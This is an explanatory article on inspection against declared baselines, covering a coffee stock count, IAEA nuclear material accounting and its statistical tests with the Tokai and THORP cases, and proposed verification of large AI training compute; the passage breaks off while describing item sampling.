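# Deviation from declared baselines as an inspection method in nuclear safeguards, financial auditing and AI verification

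## What a declared baseline is and why inspectors use one

Inspectors use a declared baseline to check whether a state or company is following a set of rules when much of its work is lawfully private. The inspected party declares what it holds or what it has done. Inspectors then work out what they should find if the declaration is true and complete, and that expectation is the declared baseline. They take their own measurements and investigate any departure too large for measurement error to explain. Nuclear inspectors have worked this way since the 1960s, and auditors of company accounts do something close to it. Researchers now propose a similar approach for the large computing facilities where companies build artificial intelligence (AI).

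Inspectors need such a method because secrecy alone is very weak evidence of a violation. A firm that enriches uranium hides the design of its machines from competitors, and an AI developer hides its training methods because they are much of what it has to sell. A violator would hide the same things. If nearly all honest parties and nearly all violators keep secrets, learning that a party keeps them barely helps an inspector tell which kind it is.

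Nuclear agreements accept that inspected states may keep some secrets. In its standard agreement text, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, undertakes to avoid undue interference in a state's peaceful nuclear work and to protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns. Some military secrecy is also lawful. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) notes that the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons allows non-explosive military uses, such as submarine propulsion. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the state must inform the agency, promise not to make weapons with the material, and agree an arrangement under which the exemption from safeguards lasts only as long as the permitted use. Inspectors therefore need a test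 that an honest party can pass while keeping most of its secrets.

### The five steps

1. The inspected party makes a declaration, usually because a treaty, law or contract obliges it to.
2. The inspectors turn the declaration into an expectation: a quantity, a reading or a pattern that they should find if the declaration holds.
3. They make an independent measurement, with their own instruments or with instruments they have tested. A reading that the inspected party could alter would add little to its word.
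4. They compare the difference between expectation and measurement with a threshold, which they fixed before they saw the result.
5. They follow up whatever exceeds the threshold, by measuring again, examining records and asking for an explanation.

A stock count shows how the steps fit together. Suppose a bank has lent money to a coffee importer, with the beans in the importer's warehouse as security. The loan contract requires a stock report every quarter but does not require the importer to reveal its customers or prices, which it wants to keep private. At the end of March the importer declares that it began the year with 40,000 kg, took in 25,000 kg and shipped 35,000 kg. The bank's inspector therefore expects 30,000 kg. She weighs all the beans on her own scale and gets 29,880 kg.

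The inspector knows from trials with the scale that a full count of this warehouse is typically off by about 100 kg in either direction (the standard deviation). Before the visit, she decided to investigate any shortfall above 200 kg. The missing 120 kg is below that threshold, so she signs the report and leaves.

In June the books again imply 30,000 kg, but the scale gives 29,400 kg. The 600 kg difference is too large to be ordinary scale error. She reweighs the bags and gets the same result. Then she asks for the delivery notes, with the customers' names covered, and finds that a 500 kg order left on the last afternoon of June but was not recorded in the books until July. The remaining 100 kg is ordinary error. Without that note, she would have known only that the declaration did not match the warehouse. The cause could have been theft, spoilage, a clerical error or a fault in the scale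 that her trials had missed.

The importer kept its customer list and prices confidential, though it had to let the inspector in and show her some documents. The method lets a party keep most of its secrets, but it requires access to what the declaration describes.

### Nuclear safeguards and company audits

The IAEA is an independent intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded by governments in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to control it. Before that, as Carlson and colleagues recount, some countries that exported reactors and fuel sent their own inspectors to see what the buyers did with them. The agency gradually took over this work, beginning in 1959 with procedures for one research reactor in Japan. Its safeguards are the legal and technical measures it uses to check whether states keep their promises. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens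 with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states in 2025. It also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container or a piece of equipment.

Most of this work rests on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement is comprehensive because it covers all nuclear material in all peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. Its sole purpose is to verify that none of this material goes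 to nuclear explosives. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force, the state sends the IAEA an initial report on all the material covered. According to the IAEA glossary, the agency builds an inventory from this report and updates it with later reports and its own inspections. That inventory is the starting point for the baseline. At the end of 2024, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* listed only four non-nuclear-armed states without a comprehensive agreement in force, and two of those, Guinea and Somalia, have since brought one into force.

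A recent case shows what happens when declarations are not kept up to date. The IAEA (2026) reports that it wrote to Iran on 29 January 2026 about nuclear facilities for which it had received no up-to-date declarations. It warned that without declarations, reports and access to verify them, it would not be able to conclude that no declared material had been diverted. Iran replied that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made the normal application of safeguards untenable. In June, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted "with grave concern" that the agency had been unable to draw any conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. Being unable to draw a conclusion is different from finding that material is missing, but it leaves open whether any was diverted, which is a serious concern with highly enriched uranium.

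The external audit of company accounts developed separately, in response to a different concern. A company's directors prepare financial statements about its income, debts and property. Shareholders and lenders rely on those statements but cannot inspect the books, and the directors have reasons to make the figures look better than they are. So an outside accountant examines the books and gives an opinion on whether the statements are free of errors large enough to influence the people who use them. The auditor sees commercially sensitive contracts, payrolls and bank records, but the public sees only the accounts and a report of a few pages. The financial statements are the declaration, and the auditor often uses outside evidence to estimate what they should show. For example, a landlord with 100 flats at a known rent should report a roughly predictable income.

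Auditors offer only what they call reasonable assurance, and the IAEA describes its aim as credible assurance, since absolute assurance is impossible. When the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada first called for nuclear safeguards in November 1945, they already conceded that no such system could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons.

### Correctness and completeness

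The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* defines a state's declaration as correct if it accurately describes the types, quantities and locations of the nuclear material in the declared inventory, and complete if it covers all the material the state had to declare. A declaration can meet either standard without meeting the other. For example, the coffee importer's report might be accurate to the kilogram about the warehouse the bank knows about but omit a second warehouse holding beans that the contract also covers.

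To check correctness, an inspector visits the declared locations and measures what is there. Completeness is harder to check because the inspector has to look for things the declaration does not mention, and no one can search an entire country. Under comprehensive agreements, the IAEA tries to detect the diversion of declared material from declared sites, undeclared production or processing at those sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the state. It can work from a list for the first objective, but for the last it has to assemble evidence from many sources, such as satellite images, trade records and traces of material in dust.

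Until the 1990s, inspectors concentrated almost entirely on declared material. The discovery of undeclared nuclear work, most famously in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, led the IAEA to put more effort into checking whether states' declarations were complete. It also led to the additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access. According to the IAEA, 144 states had such a protocol in force by the end of June 2025. A protocol alone is not enough for the agency to draw its broader conclusion that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. According to the European Union, the agency has drawn that conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others that have both a safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force.

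### What inspectors would be checking in AI

Modern AI systems, or models, are very large sets of numbers that a computer adjusts until they produce useful output, a process called training. Running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Training and inference consist mostly of multiplications and additions, and run on specialised AI chips that perform enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Developers house the chips in data centres, buildings with the power supply, cooling and fast connections that let thousands of chips work on one job.

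This work is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for numbers with fractions. A high-end AI chip can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs per second (a one followed by fifteen zeros), so ten thousand chips running at full speed for ninety days would perform nearly 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Real totals are lower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

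Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They closely guard their models, training data and code, and most of that secrecy is legal. The law now requires some of them to disclose certain facts about their models, but no treaty subjects them to anything like nuclear safeguards.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how states might verify an AI agreement if they made one. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips in use for several months, so that smaller work stays private. Much as in nuclear safeguards, inspectors would check that the declared uses of computing are what the developer claims and that they comply with the rules. They would also look for undeclared uses, whether on spare capacity in a known data centre or in a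 hidden one.

Inspectors would have more to check in AI than in nuclear safeguards, though. Nuclear material that a state has honestly declared and kept in peaceful use raises no further question. An AI developer could honestly declare a training run and still break a rule, for instance by skipping a required safety test, so inspectors would have to check more than the accuracy of the declaration. A computation is also harder to measure afterward. An inspector can weigh plutonium a month later, but a computation is over once it has run, and the chips that performed it may be on other work within minutes. Inspectors would have to rely on logs, stored copies of the model, or measurements taken during the run, such as a record of electricity use. Baker and colleagues think that such verification could eventually work, but they acknowledge that many of the technologies have yet to be built or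 tested against determined cheating.

### False alarms and missed detections

Any threshold will sometimes lead inspectors to the wrong conclusion. A false alarm occurs when measurement error alone puts an honest party's result above the threshold. Measurement error can also lower the result of a real violation, and if the result stays below the threshold for this or any other reason, the inspectors have a missed detection.

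In the coffee warehouse, where the typical error is 100 kg and the threshold is 200 kg, about one honest count in 44 will show a shortfall big enough to investigate. If someone steals 300 kg, the scale will usually show a loss of around 300 kg, but about one time in six its error will keep the figure below 200 kg and the inspector will miss the theft. She can catch more thefts by lowering the threshold to 100 kg. She will then miss a 300 kg theft only about one time in 44, but she will also investigate about one honest count in six. If she raises the threshold to 300 kg to investigate fewer honest importers, false alarms almost vanish, but she misses half of all 300 kg thefts.

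Honest counts scatter around zero loss and dishonest ones around 300 kg, and the two ranges overlap. If the inspector moves the threshold within the overlap, she gets fewer false alarms but more missed thefts, or the reverse. To reduce both, she has to reduce the scatter. With a scale whose typical error is 50 kg, the original threshold of 200 kg would produce a false alarm about once in 30,000 honest counts, and she would miss the 300 kg theft about one time in 44.

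The right threshold for an alarm depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed loss would do. The IAEA generally sets the probability of a false alarm low before it runs a test, at 1 per cent for example, to limit the number of differences it must investigate. Even at that rate, a thousand tests of honest books would produce about ten alarms, so an alarm alone does not prove cheating. False alarms are especially harmful to parties with secrets, because each investigation brings more questions and opens more records to outsiders. The harm from a missed loss depends on the material, since a bank can absorb the loss of 300 kg of coffee, but a few kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a bomb.

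## Closing a material balance and testing what is missing

Nuclear inspectors check uranium and plutonium roughly as the bank's inspector checked coffee, but they look for much smaller losses in much larger flows. They divide a plant into material balance areas, whose boundaries they choose so that the operator can measure whatever enters, leaves or stays inside. At set intervals, usually once a year, the operator cleans out the equipment and measures all the material in the area. The time between one stocktaking and the next is the material balance period.

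For each area and period, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF), which the IAEA defines as follows:

**MUF = opening inventory + increases − decreases − closing inventory**

The first three terms add up to the book inventory, which is the declared baseline. The closing inventory is what the operator finds. In the coffee warehouse, the equivalent figure was 120 kg in March and 600 kg in June. A negative MUF means that the operator found more than the books implied. (Researchers have proposed an equivalent balance for the work done by AI chips.)

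The MUF should be zero wherever the operator can count the material. Fuel for most power reactors comes in assemblies, which are sealed bundles of metal rods with serial numbers. If the books list 200 assemblies and the operator finds 199, either someone has made a mistake or an assembly is gone, and the IAEA investigates.

Other plants handle nuclear material in bulk, as powder, gas or liquid. Enrichment plants raise the proportion of uranium-235, the form of uranium that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel in acid to extract its plutonium and uranium. A solution can't be counted, so the operator weighs it or measures its volume, then analyses a sample to find its plutonium content. Each measurement is slightly wrong. Some material also sticks to the inside of pipes or ends up in scrap and waste that are hard to measure. The material unaccounted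 for (MUF) at such a plant is therefore almost never zero, even if nobody has taken anything.

The size of difference that matters depends on how much material a bomb needs. The IAEA uses significant quantities, each the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. These quantities allow for losses in processing and manufacture.

| Material | Significant quantity |
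|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 (made from thorium in a reactor) | 8 kg |
| High enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Inspectors also have a time limit. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005), a review by a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, lists the detection goals. Inspectors should detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium or high enriched uranium within a month, or within three months if the material is still inside used fuel. For low enriched or natural uranium, they have a year. The limits roughly follow the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, which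 the IAEA puts at one to three weeks for plutonium oxide.

### How measurement errors add up

Inspectors judge a MUF by comparing it with sigma MUF, the standard deviation that measurement error alone would produce in MUF if nothing were missing. This error can be random or systematic, and Croft and Burr (2021), in *Essential Statistical Concepts*, define both types in terms of repeated measurements of the same object. Random error is the difference between one reading and the average of all the readings, while systematic error is the difference between that average and the true value. For example, a scale with a flickering display has random error, and a scale calibrated with a faulty reference weight has systematic error. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the random error but not the systematic error.

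The IAEA commonly uses a simple model of both errors, which Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, writes like this:

**measured amount = true amount × (1 + r + s)**

Here *r* is the random error, which changes with every measurement, and *s* is the systematic error, which stays the same until someone recalibrates the instrument. Both are fractions with mean zero and standard deviations δ<sub>r</sub> and δ<sub>s</sub>.

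Now suppose that a plant receives *n* batches of plutonium, each of *m* kilograms, and measures every batch once on the same instrument. The error in the total is *m*(*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r*<sub>n</sub>) + *nms*. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances. The random errors therefore contribute *nm*²δ<sub>r</sub>². The systematic error is the same in every batch, so it contributes *n*²*m*²δ<sub>s</sub>². If *T* is the total received, *nm*, the standard deviation of the total is:

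**σ<sub>T</sub> = T × √(δ<sub>r</sub>²/n + δ<sub>s</sub>²)**

Random errors mostly cancel over many batches. If a plant measures 400 batches of 20 kg, with a random error of 1 per cent and a systematic error of 0.5 per cent, the random errors add up to only 4 kg over the whole 8,000 kg, but the systematic error comes to 40 kg. Better calibration will therefore usually reduce sigma MUF more than extra measurements will.

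The same calculation applies to shipments. For the stock inside the plant, part of the systematic error cancels. If the operator measures both the opening inventory *C*<sub>0</sub> and the closing inventory *C*<sub>1</sub> on an instrument that reads 1 per cent high, both figures are too high, and subtracting one from the other removes most of the error. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* works through the algebra and arrives at a formula that simplifies to this, for one measuring point of each kind:

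**σ²<sub>MUF</sub> = σ²<sub>increases</sub> + σ²<sub>decreases</sub> + (C<sub>0</sub>² + C<sub>1</sub>²)δ<sub>r</sub>² + (C<sub>1</sub> − C<sub>0</sub>)²δ<sub>s</sub>²**

Sigma MUF is the square root of the result. The formula treats the instruments that measure receipts, shipments and stock as independent. *Uncertain to Unambiguous* (Coleman, 2023), a guide for plant staff, explains that if a plant uses one scale for several of these terms, the scale's systematic error affects only the net amount.

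The IAEA compares each plant's sigma MUF with the accuracy it expects from plants of that type. It set these expectations in the 1970s from operating experience and states them as a percentage of the material in the balance.

| Type of plant | Expected uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% |
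| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% |
| Separate scrap store | 4% |
| Separate waste store | 25% |

A calculated sigma MUF can be too small. Inspectors often measure the same items as the operator, and the results can differ by more than the instruments' known properties would predict. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, attribute such gaps to "dark uncertainty", error that the calculation has missed. The sources they mention include items that differ from those used for calibration and changing conditions inside plants. If sigma MUF is too small, plants that have diverted nothing will set off more alarms than the inspectors planned for.

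### Testing for a loss

The test assumes that nothing is missing, so the true MUF is zero and any measured MUF is measurement error. If this null hypothesis is right, the measured MUF should fall within two sigma of zero about 95 per cent of the time and within three sigma about 99.7 per cent of the time. Inspectors generally use one of these limits, depending on how many false alarms they will accept. If the MUF lies outside the limit, they reject the null hypothesis and look for a cause.

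Coleman, who works for the fuel manufacturer Westinghouse, writes that most US commercial fuel plants set two-sigma and three-sigma limits, or similar ones, and respond more strongly as the MUF grows. The sigma calculation deliberately includes only measurement error, so a clerical mistake, an unmeasured loss or a theft is more likely to stand out. The test assumes the operator's figures are honest, so inspectors need other checks to catch falsified ones.

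A large reprocessing plant can lose a lot of plutonium without triggering an alarm. Suppose it handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with the expected uncertainty of 1 per cent, so that sigma MUF is 80 kg. If inspectors look only for losses and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they have to set the threshold about 1.65 sigma above zero, at 132 kg. If they also want a 95 per cent chance of detecting a real loss, the loss has to be another 1.65 sigma above the threshold, because measurement error may pull the result down. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore about 3.3 sigma, or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities.

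| True loss in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 264 kg | 33 | 95% |

The alarm is barely more likely to sound when one significant quantity is missing than when nothing is. A state could exploit this by removing a few kilograms and adjusting its accounts to the smaller stock, so that the loss appears as part of the declared MUF. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. To detect an 8 kg loss with the same confidence, the plant would need a sigma MUF of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of the plutonium it handles.

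### Shorter balance periods and running totals

Sigma MUF grows with the amount of material in the balance, so an obvious remedy is to close the balance more often. Whether this works depends on how quickly a state removes the plutonium. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over the balance period.

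Weekly balances can detect an abrupt loss very reliably. Over 50 working weeks, the plant above would handle 160 kg a week. If its 1 per cent error is mostly systematic, sigma for the week's flow is only 1.6 kg. Each weekly test could raise a false alarm, so inspectors would need a stricter threshold of about 3.1 sigma, or 5 kg, to keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5 per cent. They would still detect a sudden loss of 8 kg about 97 per cent of the time.

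That calculation leaves out the error in measuring the stock. Suppose 400 kg of plutonium is in the tanks and pipes at the end of each week, and the operator measures it with a random error of 1 per cent, or 4 kg. Each balance depends on two such measurements, so the weekly sigma rises to about 6 kg. The chance of detecting the same 8 kg loss falls to about 4 per cent.

The operator cannot solve this problem by emptying the plant every week. Lyman notes that a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, including preparation, cleaning and resolving inconsistencies. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator instead keeps a current record of each item and flow, with its uncertainty, and measures the material inside the equipment while the plant runs. Where measurement is impossible, the operator estimates the equipment's contents. Inspectors can then check the balance much more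 often, but the reliability of the result depends on those measurements and estimates.

Shorter periods help much less in detecting a slow loss. A steady loss of 8 kg a year is 0.16 kg a week, a tenth of even the smaller weekly sigma. Adding up the weekly results does not help, because each week's closing inventory is the next week's opening inventory. These figures cancel, and the sum is the MUF for the whole year, with its sigma of 80 kg.

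In the 1980s, the statisticians Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech proved a more general result, which Sandia National Laboratories summarises. If inspectors do not know the pattern of a slow loss and keep their overall rate of false alarms fixed, no combination of the intermediate balances gives them a better chance of detecting it than one balance over the whole period. Dividing the plant into smaller areas does not improve detection either. Their proof covered only random errors, but Tom Burr and Michael Hamada later found the same limitation with systematic errors. Smaller balances still help inspectors find where and when a loss occurred, though the extra measurements and paperwork soon become expensive.

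Inspectors can look for a slow loss before the end of the year with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test. They add each new MUF to a running total and compare the total with its own sigma. Small losses in the same direction add up, while random errors tend to cancel. But a sudden loss late in the year has to stand out against all the error accumulated since January.

Page's test, named after the British statistician E. S. Page, reduces this problem by forgetting some of the past. The inspectors express each balance as a number of sigmas, *x*, subtract a small allowance *k*, and add the result to a score *S* that can never fall below zero:

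**S<sub>new</sub> = max(0, S<sub>old</sub> + x − k)**

Suppose *k* is 0.5, the alarm threshold is 3, and seven balances give 0.2, −1.0, 1.1, 0.8, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.7. The score stays at zero for the first two and then rises to 0.6, 0.9, 1.9, 2.3 and 3.5. The seventh balance sets off the alarm, although no single result reaches two sigma. The apparent gain in the second balance does not offset the later losses, because the score cannot go below zero. A larger *k* makes the test better at catching sudden losses and worse at catching slow ones.

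Successive MUFs are not independent, and inspectors have to correct for this. If the operator overstates the stock at the end of March, March's MUF comes out too low and April's too high. MAPIT, the free software that Shoman describes, can remove this dependence and put the results on a common scale before applying Page's test. Analysts can also simulate many years of honest operation to find a threshold that gives the false alarm rate they want.

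Neither test solves the problem of systematic error. An instrument that reads incoming plutonium slightly high produces a small apparent loss in every balance, just as repeated small thefts would. More frequent calibration can help if each calibration's error is independent of the others. In the example, independent weekly calibrations would reduce the yearly sigma for the flow from 80 kg to about 11 kg. Real calibrations often share the same reference materials, so the improvement would be smaller.

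### Plutonium left in the equipment at Tokai

The calculations above assume that measurement error is the only innocent cause of a MUF. At a fuel plant that opened in Tokai, Japan, in 1988, plutonium on the books was missing from the measured stock, largely because it had stuck to the equipment. The plant made mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. Workers handled the powder in gloveboxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls, where it clung to surfaces and collected in cracks, corners and pores. Operators call this trapped material residual holdup.

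The operator, PNC, noticed the problem soon after the plant opened. It worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States to build a system that measured the radiation from plutonium inside the gloveboxes without opening them. According to Lyman, the system had an overall uncertainty of about 15 per cent. By 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg, so even if all of it was in the gloveboxes, the uncertainty was about 10 kg, more than one significant quantity. The IAEA could not say with 95 per cent confidence that nobody had taken enough plutonium for a bomb.

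The IAEA asked PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, recover the powder and analyse it directly. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the dispute public in 1994. The company then shut the plant and spent $100 million on removing and cleaning the old gloveboxes and installing new ones. In November 1996, it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. Most of the plutonium had never left the plant, but proving this took more than two years after the dispute became public, whereas the detection goal was one month.

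Tokai's reprocessing plant had a larger gap with less certain causes. In January 2003, Japan said the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than reactor operators had estimated was in the fuel they sent. This was nearly 3 per cent of the plutonium the plant had handled. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes that held the fuel, and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these figures so precisely, since plutonium in waste is among the hardest to measure.

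### The leak at THORP

Britain's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield, shows that material accounting can detect a loss but may do so slowly. Workers there dissolved used fuel in nitric acid and piped the liquid to an accountancy tank, where they weighed it and measured its uranium and plutonium. The tank hung from supports to allow weighing, and it moved whenever they mixed the contents. Livens and Bodel explain in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that a 1997 change to the plant's operation removed a restraint on this movement. The repeated swaying eventually broke a pipe connection.

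The leak began by August 2004, and the pipe broke completely in January 2005, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. By the time a camera inspection revealed it on 20 April, 83,000 litres had run onto the floor of a sealed, steel-lined cell. The liquid contained about 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities. Lyman (2005) gave 19 tonnes and 190 kg. The plant recovered the liquid, and no one was hurt. The operator paid a £500,000 fine, and THORP did not get permission to restart until January 2007.

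According to the plant's safety plan, staff would detect such a leak within a few days. But a float had stuck in the gauge that measured liquid on the cell floor. The gauge had been showing a low-level alarm 85 per cent of the time since 2000, and staff were used to ignoring it. They were also supposed to test liquid from the floor every three months. Between November 2003 and April 2005, they obtained only one sample from the main collection point, in August 2004. It contained 50 grams of uranium per litre, a clear sign of a leak, but the teams were unsure whose job it was to follow up. After a similar leak in 1998, an internal investigation had made 28 recommendations, but no one kept a formal record of whether the plant had carried them out.

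The leak eventually showed up in the accounts in March 2005, when safeguards staff noticed that the plant had measured less material than the fuel sent to it should have contained. Detection was slow partly because the calculations could take more than a month after each batch of work ended, and because the accountants, who were checking for missing nuclear material, had no duty to monitor the plant for leaks.

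Lyman draws a harsher conclusion. In 2001, officials from BNFL, which ran THORP, and from Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, wrote that near-real-time accountancy was "fully operational" there. After the leak, BNFL said its accounting system was not designed to track material in near real time. Euratom had its own access to the plant's process data and applied its own statistical tests, but Lyman found no sign that its inspectors noticed the leak any earlier. A loss of 20 significant quantities over at least eight months should have been much easier to detect than the diversion of a single one.

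### Can large plants meet the detection goal?

In a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?*, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which Japan was planning to build to handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. He calculated that with an uncertainty of 1 per cent and one stocktaking a year, inspectors could reliably detect only losses of at least 246 kg of plutonium, over 30 significant quantities. He considered the IAEA's goal of detecting one significant quantity a fair test of safeguards. He argued that a system that failed it would lose credibility with other states, and that national accounting systems might also be too weak to deter theft by insiders.

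According to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014), the IAEA had already accepted the arithmetic and adopted a looser goal based on what measurement could achieve at each plant. The smallest loss inspectors could expect to detect was *E* = 3.29 × δ × *A*, where δ is the relative uncertainty and *A* the amount of plutonium handled between stocktakings. Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency had lowered its standard until existing methods could meet it. The IAEA left the looser goal out of the criteria it issued in 1991, and Lyman thought this might be a way of hiding how poor the results were.

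Miller named three improvements that could change his conclusion: more accurate measurement of the main process, weekly near-real-time accountancy, and better measurement of plutonium in waste. Lyman reviewed all three in 2005 and found little progress. He pointed out that the IAEA's expected uncertainty for the main process was still 1 per cent in 2001. THORP had given him reason to doubt near-real-time accountancy, and newer radiation detectors worked well on pure material but much less well on contaminated waste.

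That last argument is weak, because an unchanged standard does not prove that instruments have stopped improving. The IAEA's 2022 glossary still gives the 1 per cent figure, which dates from the 1970s, but the agency keeps and updates a separate list of achievable accuracies for individual measurements. Still, instruments would have to be far better to overturn Miller's conclusion. If the plant in the worked example cut its uncertainty to a third, the smallest reliably detectable loss would still be 88 kg, or 11 significant quantities.

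Lyman also argued that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airport passengers did after the September 2001 attacks. This would help little with an annual balance. Even if false alarms led inspectors to investigate half of all honest balances, they would detect an 8 kg loss only about 54 per cent of the time. Kuperman and colleagues acknowledge that frequent false alarms can also make a system worse, because operators may start to ignore alarms or switch them off.

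Defenders of safeguards reply that inspectors do not rely on accounting alone. James Lovett, a former IAEA official, made the opposing case in *International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective* (Physics and Society, 1990), published the same year as Miller's paper. A state that hides a loss in the MUF still has to get the plutonium out of the building. Inspectors can put seals on tanks and cameras where used fuel enters the process. They can also check the weights, levels and flows that the plant's instruments record for signs of an undeclared withdrawal. The 264 kg in the worked example is therefore the limit of one annual test, and a state could not count on removing that much unnoticed.

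Seals and cameras work best on material that stays in one place. If inspectors seal a tank containing 50 kg of plutonium and later find the seal broken, they can remeasure the tank. With an error of 1 per cent, they would know its contents to within about half a kilogram, which is precise enough to detect the loss of a significant quantity. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks for inspectors to seal or film them all. They consider seals and cameras a useful complement to accounting, but not a substitute.

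Process monitoring can cover some of what the cameras miss, though THORP had both process data and inspectors with access to them. Such monitoring also depends on the plant's cooperation. The team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards, which Lyman regarded as the most advanced in the world, said the most important factor in their success was "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, Japan and the operator. Inspectors could expect much less cooperation from a state that was diverting plutonium. Even though Japan cooperated, by 2005 Lyman had found no report claiming that the Rokkasho system could meet the IAEA's detection goals.

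## Checking whether the declared figures are true

The test on material unaccounted for (MUF) uses the operator's own figures, so a dishonest operator can pass it by reporting false ones. Suppose a store holds 200 sealed cans with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each. Someone empties ten of them, refills them with another metal and leaves the labels and the books unchanged. The store has lost 8 kg, or one significant quantity, but the books still balance and the MUF is zero. Inspectors will find the loss only if they measure some cans themselves.

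### How many items to measure

Inspectors seldom have time to measure everything, so they choose items at random. The IAEA calculates the size of the sample like this:

**n = N × (1 − b<sup>1/d</sup>)**

Here *N* is the number of items, *d* is the number of falsified items, and *b* is the risk the inspectors accept of missing every falsified item. They don't know *d*, so they assume the case that is hardest to catch, in which the operator empties as few cans as possible. To obtain 8 kg from cans of 0.8 kg, the operator has to empty 10. If the inspectors accept a 10 per cent risk of missing all 10, *b*<sup>1/*d*</sup> is 0.1<sup>1/10</sup>, or 0.7943. The sample is then 200 × 0.2057, or 41.1, which they round up to 42 cans.

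The formula is an approximation. If inspectors check a fraction *n/N* of the cans, they miss each empty can with probability 1 − *n/N*, and all *d* of them with probability about (1 − *n/N*)<sup>d</sup>. Setting this equal to *b* and solving for *n* gives the formula. It slightly overstates the sample needed because inspectors never pick the same can twice. An exact calculation shows 41 cans would be enough.

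The IAEA commonly plans for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent. In this store, inspectors would have to measure 5, 14 or 42 cans to reach those levels. The number of cans in the store matters less than the amount of plutonium. If the same 160 kg were in 400 smaller cans, inspectors aiming for 90 per cent would need to measure only two more, 44, because the operator would have to empty 20 cans to get its 8 kg.

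The operator could instead take 4 kg from each of two such stores. If the inspectors measure 42 cans in each, they have about a 31 per cent chance of missing all five empty cans in any one store. The chance that they miss them in both stores is again about 10 per cent. In a statistical manual that Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech helped to write, the IAEA (1982) proved that the chance stays at about 10 per cent however the operator divides the theft.

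A more careful operator would take a little from many cans. Inspectors can spot an empty can with a quick radiation check, but they may need a slower, more precise measurement to notice that a fifth of the contents is missing. For planning, the IAEA manual suggests the cautious assumption that the quick check misses any shortfall smaller than four times its standard error. If that error is 5 per cent, the operator could then take almost 20 per cent from each can unnoticed. It would have to do this to about 50 cans, so inspectors need to measure only 10 cans precisely to have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one that was tampered with.

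The operator could also take 5 per cent from each of the 200 cans. Every can in the sample would be short, but each shortfall may be too small to distinguish from measurement error, so inspectors have to look at the differences together.

### Scaling the differences up to the whole stock

For each item they measure, inspectors subtract their own figure from the operator's. They average these differences over a group of similar items and multiply by the number of items in the group:

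**D = N × average (operator's figure − inspector's figure)**

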